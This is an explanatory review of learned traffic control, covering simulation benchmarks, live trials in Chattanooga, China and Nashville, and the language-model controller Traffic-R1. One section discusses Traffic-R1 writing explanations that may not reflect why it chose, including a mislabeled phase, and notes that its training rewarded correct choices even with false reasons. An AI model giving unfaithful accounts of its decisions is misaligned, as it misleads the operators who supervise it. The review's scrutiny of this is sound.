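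| | Queue upstream | Queue downstream | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase A | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Phase B | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Phase B, failing detector | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Phase B gets green although its queue is shorter, because the road beyond it is clear. If phase B's detector fails and reports three vehicles instead of nine, phase A gets green. While the detector keeps reporting three, phase B waits until A's pressure drops below 3, however long B's real queue becomes.

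A learned controller that reads the same faulty detector gets the same wrong number. An engineer can work out on paper how max-pressure will respond to that number, but has to test a neural network to find out how it will respond.

### Simulated gains and changes in demand

Several recent simulations show gains over actuated signals, the baseline that matters most to many authorities. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) reports 34 per cent less delay at a junction in Kuwait, using only the kind of vehicle counts its fixed sensors already supply. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reports 5 to 20 per cent less delay on a corridor in Coral Gables, Florida. Despite the title, the test took place in a simulator calibrated with the city's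 data. In *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026), which covers 12 signals, vehicles' total time fell from 2,303 to 1,878 hours, or 18 per cent, compared with the city's plan.

A policy can do well in such a test by learning the particular traffic it trained on. Huang and colleagues point out that if the share of vehicles turning left never changes, a policy may memorise a timetable, such as switching every 15 seconds, and ignore its detectors.

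Kwesiga and colleagues tested this with different patterns of demand, each specifying how many vehicles travel from each approach to each exit. They trained one policy on pattern A only and another on patterns A, B and C. They then tested both on patterns D, E and F, which neither had met. Their distance measure is 0 for identical patterns and rises towards 1 as patterns differ:

| Test pattern | Distance from A | Distance from the nearest of A, B and C | Result |
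|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | both policies beat actuated control on most movements |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | the three-pattern policy did better on busy movements |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | the one-pattern policy did worse than actuated control on eastbound traffic; the three-pattern policy beat it on most movements |

This was a hard test for the learned policies because the researchers optimised the actuated signals separately for each test pattern. The three-pattern policy had its clearest advantage where including patterns B and C brought its training closer to the test pattern. On pattern E, where including them brought it almost no closer, the two policies performed about equally. The result supports training on a wide range of demand, but does not show that the policy could handle traffic far outside that range, such as an evacuation or a diversion from a closed motorway.

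Huang and colleagues trained policies on the morning peak at five simulated junctions in Taoyuan, Taiwan, with about 4,800 vehicles an hour, then tested them on late-evening traffic of about 1,800. Some policies trained with fixed turning shares. For others, the researchers varied the shares at random in each training run. Average travel times were:

| Controller | Peak | Late evening |
|---|---|---|
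| Fixed-time plan | 384 s | 129 s |
| Max-pressure | 266 s | 127 s |
| RL, fixed turning shares | 250 s | 130 s |
| RL, varied turning shares | 231 s | 124 s |

Both RL rows show the version that also receives data from neighbouring junctions. In the evening, the policy trained on fixed shares was slightly slower than a plan with no detectors. The policy trained on varied shares did better, but it beat max-pressure by only 2 per cent in the evening, compared with 13 per cent in the peak. In the peak, its average waiting time was 7 per cent longer than that of the policy trained on fixed shares, so which policy is better depends on the measure.

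### Sim2Signal: four ways a simulator differs from a street

Changed demand is one problem among several. Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, separate the sim-to-real gap into four parts and measure each on its own:

- An observation gap means that detectors report something other than the true traffic.
- An action gap means that the signal carries out a command late or refuses it.
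- A transition gap means that vehicles respond differently to the same lights, for example in snow.
- A reward gap means that the authority wants something other than what the training rewarded.

The benchmark has 33 settings across these gaps and ten road networks from five places: Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Each network has one to 16 signals. The researchers trained two base controllers in the CityFlow simulator, then ran them in a second simulator, SUMO, which stands in for the real world. One controller uses deep Q-learning, and the other, PressLight, is a learned method built around max-pressure. Before adding any gap, the researchers calibrated the two simulators so that average travel times differed by at most 19 seconds.

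They also tested 18 remedies. One, domain randomisation, varies the simulator at random during training so that the policy encounters many conditions. Reconstruction trains a second network to estimate the true traffic from faulty readings. Delayed-Q predicts what the traffic will look like when a late command takes effect.

The next table gives the deep Q-learning controller's median increase in travel time across all ten networks and four severity levels, calculated from Al Rafi and colleagues' published results. For comparison, the median trip in the training simulator took 95 seconds.

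| What changes | Increase without a remedy | Increase with a remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal responds 20 to 60 s late | 466 s | 60 s | Delayed-Q |
| Detectors cover only the last 10 to 100 m | 322 s | 54 s | reconstruction |
| Short coverage, random errors and failures together | 252 s | 74 s | reconstruction |
| Random errors in vehicle counts | 102 s | 30 s | reconstruction |
| Drivers and vehicles behave differently | 76 s | 46 s | domain randomisation |
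| Some detectors fail completely | 69 s | 138 s | reconstruction |

Restrictions on which phase may follow which, the other kind of action gap, did comparatively little harm. The remedies also dealt with them well.

Some controllers broke down completely, which the medians don't show. When simulated rain made vehicles slower to accelerate and brake at one Bullhead City junction, average travel time under deep Q-learning rose from about 2 minutes to 36. With a fixed-time plan in the same rain, it was about 3.5 minutes. The largest increases were generally on congested networks, where conventional signal plans are also most sensitive to small errors.

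Even mild sensor errors can remove the advantage of learning. With random count errors at the lowest of the four levels and nothing done to correct them, the deep Q-learning controller was slower than max-pressure on six of the ten networks. With reconstruction, it was faster than max-pressure on six.

### Why late commands do the most harm and are easiest to correct

The benchmark delays commands to represent signals that show drivers a countdown before the light changes. The controller decides every 10 seconds and each command takes effect 20 to 60 seconds later, so two to six commands are still pending. Suppose a queue builds on the side street and the controller requests green. Nothing changes for 20 seconds and the queue keeps growing, so the controller requests green again. By the time the second request takes effect, the queue may have cleared and the main road may be backing up.

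On the 16-signal Tempe network, a 20-second delay raised average travel time under a learned controller from 76 to 554 seconds. Max-pressure, which is not learned, did no better, at 582 seconds, so the problem affects any controller that reacts to current queues without allowing for the delay.

Delayed-Q works because the controller has a record of its pending commands. It uses a learned model to predict, command by command, how the queues will look when the next one takes effect. In Tempe, this reduced travel time to 96 seconds. Training with the delay but without the prediction was much less effective, with a median increase in travel time of about 350 seconds across all networks. Delayed-Q assumed a 20-second delay, but it also helped when the true delay was 60 seconds.

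Authorities whose signals have no countdown may never face delays this long. For them, detector coverage is probably the larger concern.

### Where the remedies made things worse

A failed detector in the benchmark reports zero vehicles for a simulated hour, so its lane appears empty. The fault is realistic. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loop detectors, in which 25 per cent sent no data and the others missed an average of 29 per cent of their measurements.

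At a single junction in Cologne, travel time without a remedy rose by 60 seconds when each detector had a 50 per cent chance of failing. All six remedies did worse, and the best of them added 171 seconds. Two of them, domain randomisation and reconstruction, each let 1,001 vehicles through in the hour, compared with 1,784 without a remedy. The identical totals suggest that both controllers got stuck on the same phase and never served the other approaches.

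The recorded average queue in these two runs was zero vehicles, although average travel time was around seven minutes. The benchmark apparently measures queues through the same failed detectors. If a traffic centre's dashboard also relied on the detectors that feed the controller, operators would see empty roads while drivers sat at a red light. Operators therefore need an independent source, such as a camera or phone data.

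One reason for the failure may be that training covered only chances of detector failure between 10 and 30 per cent. But remedies also did harm within that range. At a single Tempe junction with a 20 per cent chance of failure, the best remedy added 18 seconds, compared with 11 for doing nothing. Reconstruction can correct a noisy count because the count still carries some information about the queue, whereas a reading stuck at zero carries none.

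Detector faults do not affect a fixed-time plan, because it does not use detector data. At a Bullhead City junction with a 50 per cent chance of detector failure, the fixed plan gave an average travel time of 183 seconds, against 2,499 for deep Q-learning and 972 for max-pressure. Without faults, deep Q-learning had been about a third faster than the fixed plan. An authority could get most of deep Q-learning's speed and most of the fixed plan's reliability by switching automatically to the fixed plan when too many detectors stop sending data.

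### How far the benchmark can be trusted

Al Rafi and colleagues used a second simulator, adjusted to match the first, as their "real world", and took no measurements on a real street. The second simulator contains vehicles but no pedestrians. Apart from the combined sensor problems, they tested each gap separately, whereas a real junction could have a failed detector, a late signal and rain at the same time.

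They also ran each experiment with a single random seed, the number that fixes all the chance events, so the medians are more reliable than any single case. In the rain that brought traffic under deep Q-learning to a standstill in Bullhead City, PressLight needed only 141 seconds, so that one trained deep Q-learning policy may have been unusually fragile. At several junctions, failure chances of 5 and 20 per cent gave exactly the same result, probably because the same detectors failed both times.

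The scoring favoured the remedies. Each could use up to 100 hours in the stand-in for the real world during training, and its score is the average of its five best versions. A city could not test dozens of versions on its drivers and keep the best. The evidence that remedies did harm when detectors failed is more convincing because the harm appeared despite this generous scoring.

### Tests with real signal equipment

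Researchers can make a simulation more realistic with a software-in-the-loop test, which runs a copy of the street signal controller's own software alongside the simulated traffic. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this method to reproduce the existing actuated timings at seven junctions on a real corridor. The learned controller performed significantly better than these timings, and it remained robust when demand was 5 per cent higher or 10 per cent lower. The method makes the baseline realistic, but it does not show how the learned policy would perform with the street controller.

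Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a physical signal controller to the simulation, which can reveal late or rejected commands before the system controls real traffic. Al Rafi and colleagues cite such work with commercial controllers, but note that systems built and tested for a single site rarely show which of several fixes closed the gap between simulation and street.

Learned control has reached live roads in at least one form, the variable speed limits near Nashville that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*. At junctions, a trial in Chattanooga, Tennessee, led by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory, shows what a research controller needs to run real signals. *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, in which the controller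 ran four junctions on Shallowford Road from 11:30 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. on four days in June 2021.

The NREL team used model predictive control rather than reinforcement learning, which it planned to use next. Model predictive control calculates the best splits for the traffic it measures, using a traffic model written by engineers. A learned policy would need the same sensors, data links and fallback.

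### What NREL had to solve in Chattanooga

Much of the work went into sensing. Each junction had a fish-eye camera that gave a clear view directly below it but a poor one further away, where growing queues are most visible. The team therefore used the camera at one junction to look down the road towards the next. They drew several virtual detectors in each lane and kept those whose counts and occupancy formed a clear curve from free flow to congestion. Some approaches had no good detector, so the algorithm used a constant based on past observations and could not respond to an unusual queue there.

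Live speed data from the navigation company TomTom helped on two motorway ramps. Elsewhere, each stretch of road in the feed covered several junctions, so the data was useless for timing the signals at any one of them. The team averaged camera and TomTom data over five minutes to stop the timings from swinging back and forth, but this also slowed the response.

The city also had to upgrade the software in its signal controllers, and the manufacturer supplied a server to pass commands to them. The camera data was available only inside the city's network. Before sending any new timing, a program checked that the controllers could accept it. The algorithm could change only the splits, and it produced new ones about every four minutes.

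City engineers and researchers watched throughout. Their screens showed the signal controllers' displays, the junction cameras and a dashboard of the incoming sensor data, so they could compare what the algorithm received with what was happening on the road. Another camera covered a motorway exit, where a long queue could have reached fast traffic. The team had saved the old timings and restored them after each session. Supervising four junctions this closely for two hours a day took a team of people.

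The changes in delay were:

| | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon to 1 p.m., compared with the week before | −30% | −30% | −23% | −8% |
| Noon to 1 p.m., compared with the week after | −20% | −32% | −23% | −17% |
| Estimate from individual vehicle traces | −57% | −61% | −47% | −14% |

The first two rows average about 23 per cent and include the side streets. The third, which comes from a different data supplier, averages 45 per cent for the same four days. The trial is evidence that delay fell, but the data sources differ too much to give a precise figure.

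The trial had no comparison road, and traffic was still changing after the pandemic. The old plan also gave westbound drivers turning left on a bridge too little green time, so their queue spilled back, while drivers going straight had more than they needed. An engineer could have corrected this obvious fault by hand, so ordinary retiming might have brought part of the gain. Wang and colleagues say the system needs more work before it can run around the clock.

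After the trial, the NREL team built a simulation of the road with virtual detectors in the same positions as the real ones. A policy trained there would learn from the same kind of incomplete data it would receive on the street, which should reduce the observation gap.

### What the reward leaves out

A reward based on total vehicle delay gives little weight to small groups. Suppose a policy makes 60 left-turning drivers an hour wait an extra minute each, adding 3,600 seconds of delay, but saves 900 drivers on the main road 5 seconds each, or 4,500 seconds. Total delay falls, so the reward improves. Kwesiga and colleagues observed this effect on pattern D, where two left turns with 60 vehicles an hour had slightly more delay under the policy than under actuated control, although the policy did better on most other movements.

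Such a reward gives no weight to pedestrians. Al Rafi and colleagues leave them to future work, and Huang and colleagues count only four-wheeled vehicles. A policy trained this way is not rewarded for giving a quiet side street more than its minimum green, even if twenty people are waiting to cross the main road. An authority could add pedestrians' waiting time to the reward, but the controller would then need a sensor that counts them, because a push button can't distinguish one person from twenty. The authority could instead set a fixed limit on how long anyone waits, which requires only the button.

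Adding a fairness term to the reward can favour gridlock. Al Rafi and colleagues first measured fairness as the difference in the number of vehicles served between approaches with traffic waiting. If one approach had served 400 vehicles and another 300, the penalty would be based on a difference of 100. In gridlock, they might have served only 10 and 8, a difference of 2. Gridlocked policies therefore scored better than genuinely fair ones. The researchers corrected this by also penalising waiting time, which is very long in gridlock.

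They then tested what happens when an authority's goals differ from the training reward, using goals that emphasised efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness. A policy trained directly on the authority's goal always did better than the transferred one. Of three remedies, only the one that estimated the authority's priorities from the scores of trial runs improved results overall. It could not do worse than the original policy because it kept that policy as an option. The other two usually made results worse.

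### Training for safety

Crash risk is hard to put into a reward because simulated vehicles hardly ever crash, as SUMO turns would-be collisions into emergency stops. Al Rafi and colleagues therefore count near misses by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the difference in speed. A car travelling at 13 metres per second, 10 metres behind one travelling at 5, would hit it in 1.25 seconds if neither changed speed. A time to collision below 1.5 seconds counts as a conflict, and each vehicle counts at most once per run.

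This covers only rear-end conflicts, not those between a turning car and oncoming traffic or between a car and a pedestrian. It also depends on how realistically the simulated drivers brake, which is one of the things most likely to differ on the street.

A penalty for conflicts makes dangerous behaviour less likely but cannot rule it out, because a large enough saving in delay can outweigh the penalty. Rules that must never be broken, such as minimum greens and clearance times, therefore need a filter like the one Kwesiga and colleagues used, and live systems need such checks too. In Sim2Signal, a signal that received a forbidden request ignored it and held the current phase, which wasted time. Replacing the request with the policy's best permitted choice reduced travel times for every remedy the researchers tested it with.

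These filters enforce only the rules that engineers give them. A policy can meet every minimum green and clearance time and still leave a side street on red for ten minutes, unless engineers have also set a maximum wait.

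## Machine timing measured against human experts: Traffic-R1

Most studies of learned signal control compare one program with another, but in *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) also compared theirs with the people who run a city's signals. Traffic-R1 is a small language model (a neural network trained on text) with 3 billion parameters. It receives a written description of the traffic at a junction, writes out a reason and names the phase that should get green. Zou and colleagues report that queues on a live network serving over 55,000 drivers a day were more than 5 per cent shorter than under human operators, and that the operators had less than half as much work.

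### What "as good as an expert" can mean

A signal controller might make the same choices as experts, move traffic better than they do, or save them work. Success at one of these does not imply success at the others.

In Bangkok, researchers measured traffic for a week under police control, then for a week under automatic signals timed with a program called TRANSYT. According to *Supervised learning from human performance at the computationally hard problem* (Box, 2014), the police did better on throughput, delay and speed in all but a few scenarios. Bangkok kept the automatic signals anyway, and the researchers who measured the traffic called freeing officers for other duties a key success.

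### How Traffic-R1 learned from 11 experts

For each of four phases, Traffic-R1 receives the number of vehicles queuing and the number approaching on three stretches of road. The phases are north-south through traffic, north-south left turns, east-west through traffic and east-west left turns.

Zou and colleagues first built a set of 3,000 traffic scenarios. For each one, a base model proposed a signal phase, a simulator tested how well it worked, and two experts from a group of eleven reviewed it. If they rejected the phase, they supplied the correct one. The researchers recorded only the final choices, without reasons, so that the model would develop its own reasoning.

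The training reward had two parts:

reward = w₁ × match + w₂ × format

The match score is 1 if the model picks the experts' phase and 0 otherwise, so the second-best phase scores the same as the worst. The format score is 1 if the answer has the required layout. The model writes several answers to the same scenario, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers match, the average match score is 0.25. The matching answers are 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the others are 0.25 below it and become less likely.

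In the second stage, Traffic-R1 trained with reinforcement learning on a simulated 4 by 4 grid of junctions with up to 8,000 vehicles an hour. The reward now depended on queues and waiting times over a whole run, and was divided equally among all the decisions in that run. A bad decision in a good run therefore got as much credit as the good ones, and the training could separate them only by comparing many runs. Neighbouring junctions made their decisions in turn, so that each could send the next a written message to use in its decision.

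Because the first stage rewards matching the experts, a high match rate on those 3,000 scenarios would show only that the training had worked, since a model could score perfectly by memorising the answers. Independent validation needs new scenarios, and experts who choose a phase before they see the model's proposal. Zou and colleagues' reviewers started from a proposal, and people tend to accept a reasonable suggestion, so their answers may be biased towards the base model's choices.

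Even a well-designed agreement test counts any decision that differs from the experts' as an error, including a better one, so it can't show that a machine outperforms them.

### Benchmark and incident results

Zou and colleagues tested Traffic-R1 on simulated traffic from Jinan (12 junctions) and Hangzhou (16 junctions), with a new choice of phase every 20 seconds. Average travel times in seconds were:

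| Controller | Jinan 1 | Jinan 2 | Jinan 3 | Hangzhou 1 | Hangzhou 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 453 | 370 | 385 | 498 | 409 |
| Max-pressure | 274 | 246 | 246 | 290 | 350 |
| Advanced-CoLight, trained on the 4 by 4 grid | 347 | 346 | 343 | 485 | 523 |
| Advanced-CoLight, trained on each test dataset | 247 | 236 | 243 | 285 | 323 |
| Traffic-R1 | 270 | 240 | 238 | 278 | 324 |

Traffic-R1 transferred to new roads far better than Advanced-CoLight, a conventional reinforcement learning controller, but it beat max-pressure, which needs no training, by only 1.5 to 7 per cent. Zou and colleagues write that Traffic-R1 also beat controllers trained on the five test datasets, but its travel times were longer than Advanced-CoLight's on three of them. Its waiting times were shorter on all five.

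Much of this ability was already present in general language models. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model with no special traffic training, came within 2.3 per cent of Traffic-R1's travel time on every dataset. *OracleTSC*, a paper on another language-model controller, describes this kind of training as unstable and its gains over pretrained models as limited. Traffic-R1's training may mainly have enabled a much smaller model to perform about as well.

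No people took part in the benchmark, and it used the same simulator as the second stage of training, so it provides little evidence about the sim-to-real gap or how the model compares with human experts.

The incident test does involve expert judgement. Zou and colleagues summarised traffic departments' records into 200 short descriptions and used the managers' responses as the correct answers. Traffic-R1 was not trained on incident reports, so this is a fairer test of agreement than the original 3,000 scenarios. It matched the managers in 85 per cent of cases and differed in 30. Two much larger general models did better, Qwen2.5 (88 per cent) and DeepSeek-R1 (93 per cent). Random choice scored 25 per cent.

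Some of the correct answers are debatable. The answer is green for east-west traffic when a crash causes congestion in the eastbound lane, but green for north-south traffic when vehicles have spun out in the westbound lane. Either could be sensible, depending on whether the priority is to clear a queue or to keep cars away from a hazard, but the descriptions are too short to show which priority applies. None of the four phases stops all traffic, which an officer might do after a car has hit a pedestrian.

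In a separate simulation where 5 per cent of vehicles were emergency vehicles, those vehicles took an average of 216 seconds to complete their trips under Traffic-R1 and 288 under max-pressure. Max-pressure has no rule that favours ambulances, so a baseline with ordinary emergency priority would have been harder to beat. A survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations*, cites a comparison in which hand-written priority rules handled an emergency better than rules generated by a language model.

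### Six weeks at ten junctions

The live deployment covers ten connected junctions in the central business district of a large Chinese city, which Zou and colleagues do not name. Cameras and radar measure the traffic. For routine traffic, a separate model forecasts the next day's traffic from the past 30 days, Traffic-R1 turns the forecast into a timing plan, and experts at the traffic authority review the plan and give final approval. Regulations and safety rules make it infeasible for Traffic-R1 to control routine traffic in real time. It can adjust the signals immediately only during incidents, under expert supervision.

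The trial alternated between Traffic-R1 and manual control week by week for six weeks. Zou and colleagues measured the weekday evening peak, from 4 to 7.30 p.m., so each method had at most 15 evenings:

| | Manual control | Traffic-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | −9.3% |
| Maximum queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | −4.4% |
| Daily working hours | 2+ | 0.5+ | about −75% |

The headline figure of "more than 5 per cent" is conservative for the average queue but too high for the maximum. Alternating the two methods by week is a better design than a before-and-after study, because a gradual seasonal change affects both methods. But with only three weeks of each, one unusual week could account for much of the difference. Li and colleagues point out in their survey that the trial did not match the two methods for demand or estimate the uncertainty, and that its queue figures have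 no unit.

What the operators did in the manual weeks is also unclear. If two hours is the total for all ten junctions, each junction got about 12 minutes a day, so the operators must have adjusted plans rather than switched every light by hand. The trial did not include a well-timed actuated or adaptive system, which would be the most useful baseline for other cities. Some of the gain may come from the daily forecasts, if the operators did not have them in the manual weeks.

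The workload figure covers the hours people spent planning phases and responding to incidents. Since both values are open-ended, the 75 per cent reduction is only approximate. If the true figures were 2.1 and 0.9 hours, it would be 57 per cent, so "more than half" is a safer claim.

Fewer hours could mean that the plans were good and needed little correction, or that the experts accepted them without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. The trial's results can't distinguish between these explanations unless Zou and colleagues also report how many plans the experts changed and how many bad plans they missed.

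Even so, the evidence for Traffic-R1 is unusually strong for a language model in traffic management. Of the 127 reports in Li and colleagues' survey, 97 describe offline or simulated tests with a quantitative comparison. Traffic-R1 is the only live pilot, and none of the reports documents sustained routine use.

### A game player and police officers against automatic signals

Box turned a traffic simulator into a computer game to compare a person with the commercial systems MOVA and SCOOT. The player watched the vehicles from above and chose a phase for each junction every 10 simulated seconds. Box then trained neural networks to copy the player's choices. One network had only the loop-detector data available to the commercial systems, while another had a compressed record of vehicles' positions and speeds. Average delays per vehicle were:

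| Controller | Single T-junction | Three junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial system | 24.0 s (MOVA) | 49.8 s (SCOOT) |
| Copy of the player, loop data | 21.5 s | 33.3 s |
| Reinforcement learning, position and speed data | 23.2 s | 27.2 s |
| Copy of the player, position and speed data | 18.3 s | 25.4 s |
| Player | 16.7 s | 25.4 s |

Vehicles were delayed about half as much under the player as under SCOOT, but the conditions were favourable. The player was one person, known to be good at the game, who could see every vehicle. The game paused for each decision, and the player took a break after every seven and a half minutes.

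The copies help separate the effect of strategy from that of better information. At the three junctions, the copy with loop data achieved about two thirds of the player's improvement over SCOOT, so better information can't explain most of the improvement. Some of the rest may come from safety limits built into SCOOT, which Box could not inspect, whereas the player and the copies had no maximum green.

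Box trained the copies to agree with the player but judged them by delay, an independent measure. The copies also needed little training. The one for the three junctions learned from 1,080 decisions, compared with 280,800 for reinforcement learning.

Field evidence on how well police officers direct traffic is mixed. Mahalel, Shiftan and Gur (1991) found that officers handled congested junctions better than an actuated signal, as measured by throughput and degree of saturation, mainly because they used long cycles, which waste less time on phase changes. Cherukumalli (2016), in *Handling Traffic for Major Events*, studied officers before and after football games at Clemson University, where crowds exceed 80,000. The officers' extremely long cycles increased delay compared with optimised timings. They also misjudged how long vehicles had been queuing, so vehicles on some approaches waited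 far longer than those on others.

The two findings are compatible, because lengthening the cycle saves progressively less time on phase changes while making drivers wait longer at red. An officer can therefore do well on throughput and badly on delay. Cherukumalli's comparison also put the officers at a disadvantage, because the optimised timings came from traffic counts they did not have at the time, and the delays came from a simulation.

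Officers also can't see what happens further up the road. Parr, Herrera and colleagues explain in *Effect of manual traffic control on evacuation time estimates* (2020) that long green lights save time at the officer's own junction but can build queues that block neighbouring ones.

Parr (2014), in *Analysis and Modeling of Manual Traffic Control for Signalized Intersections*, found that officers nonetheless directed traffic in much the same way wherever they worked, extending green for the busiest directions. A model trained to match officers like those at Clemson could score very well on agreement with them and still learn to hold greens too long.

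### Language models in a motorway control room

Operators also have to decide whom to call and which lanes to close after a crash. At Autostrade per l'Italia, an Italian motorway company, the manual for this is 600 pages long. In *Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway*, Cercola, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built two assistants for the company's radio-room operators.

One assistant gives GPT-4o mini, a small general language model, the most relevant past incidents and manual pages, and lets it write the response. The other uses language models only to translate. The first turns the operator's description into structured data, an optimisation program picks the actions from a map of past incidents, and a second language model puts them into plain language. The program looks for the sequence with the lowest expected cost, where each action costs:

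cost = time the action takes + penalty / number of times operators have used it

The penalty is the average time an action takes. If the average is 10 minutes, an 8-minute action that operators have used twice scores 13 (8 + 10/2), while a 10-minute action they have used 50 times scores 10.2 (10 + 10/50). The program ranks the lower score first, so it recommends the familiar action. This guards against eccentric advice, but it also treats frequent use as a sign of quality.

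Cercola and colleagues tested both assistants on 300 past events and scored how closely the wording of the advice matched the actions in the manual. Both did well except on breakdowns. Some stopped vehicles restart without help, so doing nothing can be the right response, but "take no action" scored badly because the manual prescribes several steps. When the researchers made small changes to the descriptions that should not have affected the response, the assistant with the optimisation program gave more consistent advice, so they recommend it. No operators took part, so the study does not show whether either assistant would save time or improve decisions.

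Li and colleagues' survey describes a simpler use, in which an operator asks a question and a language model writes the database query. One such system, TP-GPT, answered 80 per cent of 50 test questions flawlessly, compared with 44 per cent for the general-purpose model GPT-4 Turbo. Errors can be hard to notice because a faulty query may run normally and return a plausible number.

### Whether written reasons help a supervisor

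Traffic-R1 explains each choice in ordinary language. In one example, it chose east-west traffic because 18 vehicles were queuing there and 13 more were approaching. A supervisor can check those numbers against a camera. If the explanation describes a road as empty but the camera shows a queue, a detector has probably failed. But a display of the input data would reveal the same fault without a written explanation.

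Traffic-R1 can also produce a wrong explanation for a sensible choice. In another example, many students were waiting to walk from north to south. Traffic-R1 picked the phase for north-south through traffic, which often lets people walk in the same direction, but its output mislabeled this as a pedestrian crossing phase. A supervisor who relied on that label might think all cars had stopped.

More fundamentally, the stated reason may not have produced the action. Zou and colleagues raise this objection to systems that add an explanation after another controller has chosen. Traffic-R1 writes its reason before it chooses, so the reason can influence the choice, but its training did not reward true reasons. In the first stage, a false reason followed by the signal phase the experts chose received the full score. In the second, the reward depended on the traffic.

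An evaluator could test whether Traffic-R1's stated reasons drive its choices by changing the facts they cite. If the model attributes its choice of phase to 18 queuing vehicles, the evaluator could reduce the number to 2, leave longer queues on the other approaches and run the model again. If it still chose the same phase, the queue was probably not the cause. Zou and colleagues report no such test. In their survey, Li and colleagues list the faithfulness of explanations among the next research priorities, and they warn that plausible reasoning can encourage operators to rely too much on poorly supported advice.

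The volume of text is another obstacle. At the benchmark's rate of one choice per junction every 20 seconds, Traffic-R1 would generate 6,300 explanations for ten junctions in one evening peak. Its answers average 437 tokens, or word fragments, so the total would be about 2.75 million, more than anyone could read during a shift. Written reasons are more practical for occasional decisions, such as an incident response, or for investigating a complaint afterwards.

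An authority could test whether written reasons help reviewers by giving them a mixture of good and deliberately flawed plans. All the reviewers would see the traffic data, but only half would also see the reasons. If the reasons help, the reviewers who see them should catch more of the flawed plans without rejecting more of the good ones.

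## Nashville's learned speed limits: how the system was built and constrained

On Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, a policy trained by reinforcement learning has set speed limits since 8 March 2024 without an expert approving them first. Traffic-R1's routine plans, by contrast, need that approval before they reach a signal. The Nashville limits appear on 67 gantries, the frames that hold electronic signs over the road, along 17 miles of motorway that carry about 160,000 vehicles a day. The policy makes a new decision for each gantry every 30 seconds, or 8,040 decisions an hour, which is far too many for operators to approve.

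Nashville's electronic speed signs are relevant to signal control because a learned policy runs them on a live road from a traffic management centre. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the policy at Vanderbilt University, published its design, its code and a recording of one morning peak, so outsiders can reproduce its decisions. Drivers who ignore the limits can get a ticket, according to NewsChannel 5's *Electronic signs go live on I-24 Smart Corridor indicating speed limit changes*.

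A variable speed limit (VSL) changes with traffic, and its main purpose on I-24 is to slow drivers before they reach the back of a queue. According to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor*, traffic on part of the road has grown by more than 60 per cent since 2005, and the state cannot afford to widen it further. The VSL signs went live in June 2023. Before the learned policy was introduced, hand-written rules set each limit close to the slowest traffic speed measured near the gantry.

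### Five numbers for each decision

The controller for each gantry receives:

- speed and occupancy from a radar sensor near the gantry, usually a little downstream
- speed and occupancy from the sensor assigned to the next gantry upstream
- the limit just chosen for the next gantry downstream

Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in their paper *MARVEL*. They left out vehicle counts because they found them uninformative and potentially misleading.

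The system chooses a speed limit for each gantry in order, starting with the one furthest downstream, and uses each choice as an input for the next gantry upstream. The signs change only after all the limits have been chosen, so a jam at one gantry can lower limits for well over a mile upstream in a single update.

All the controllers use the same neural network. This let the researchers train a few controllers and then run many, but they had to assume that every gantry has the same job and the same permitted speed limits.

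About 60 radar units cover the corridor, and each reports average speeds every 30 seconds. The policy receives an average over 90 seconds, which reduces noise but delays its response. If traffic slows suddenly from 60 to 15 mph and the same number of vehicles pass in each interval, the average falls to 45 mph after 30 seconds, 30 mph after 60 seconds and 15 mph after 90 seconds.

When there are several radar units between one gantry and the next, the software uses data from the most critical one. If occupancy is high at all the units or low at all of them, it chooses the unit with the lowest speed. Otherwise it chooses the one with the highest occupancy. This keeps free-flowing traffic at one unit from masking a short queue at another. The software also interpolates missing data, but this doesn't help when a sensor sends a wrong value that looks plausible.

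### A reward with a heavy penalty for missing a jam

The policy picks one of five limits: 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. In training, each controller's reward combined three terms:

reward = 0.2 × adaptability + 0.3 × safety + 0.5 × mobility

Adaptability is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything but 30. Otherwise it is 0.

The safety score depends on the difference between the limits on neighbouring signs. A limit more than 10 mph above the next one downstream loses 2 points for every 10 mph of difference, while an orderly step down earns a positive score. Next to a gantry showing 30, both 30 and 40 score 0, so that the policy can either extend the jam warning or begin the step up.

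Mobility rises from 0 for stationary traffic to 1 at 70 mph:

mobility = (e^(v/70) − 1) / (e − 1)

Here v is the measured traffic speed, capped at 70. If traffic at a gantry is moving at 20 mph and the next gantry downstream shows 30, three of the possible choices score as follows:

| Limit shown | Adaptability | Safety | Mobility | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
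| 40 | −10 | 0 | 0.19 | −1.90 |
| 60 | −10 | −6 | 0.19 | −3.70 |

Mobility has the largest weight, but it adds at most 0.5, while failing to show 30 in a jam subtracts 2. The mobility score is the same in every row because it depends on traffic speed, not on the sign. A limit can change the score only later, if drivers respond.

The safety term rewards speed limits that step down gradually from one sign to the next. The theory is that drivers who slow down in stages brake less abruptly, but none of the three terms measures crashes.

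### Training on seven miles, testing on seventeen

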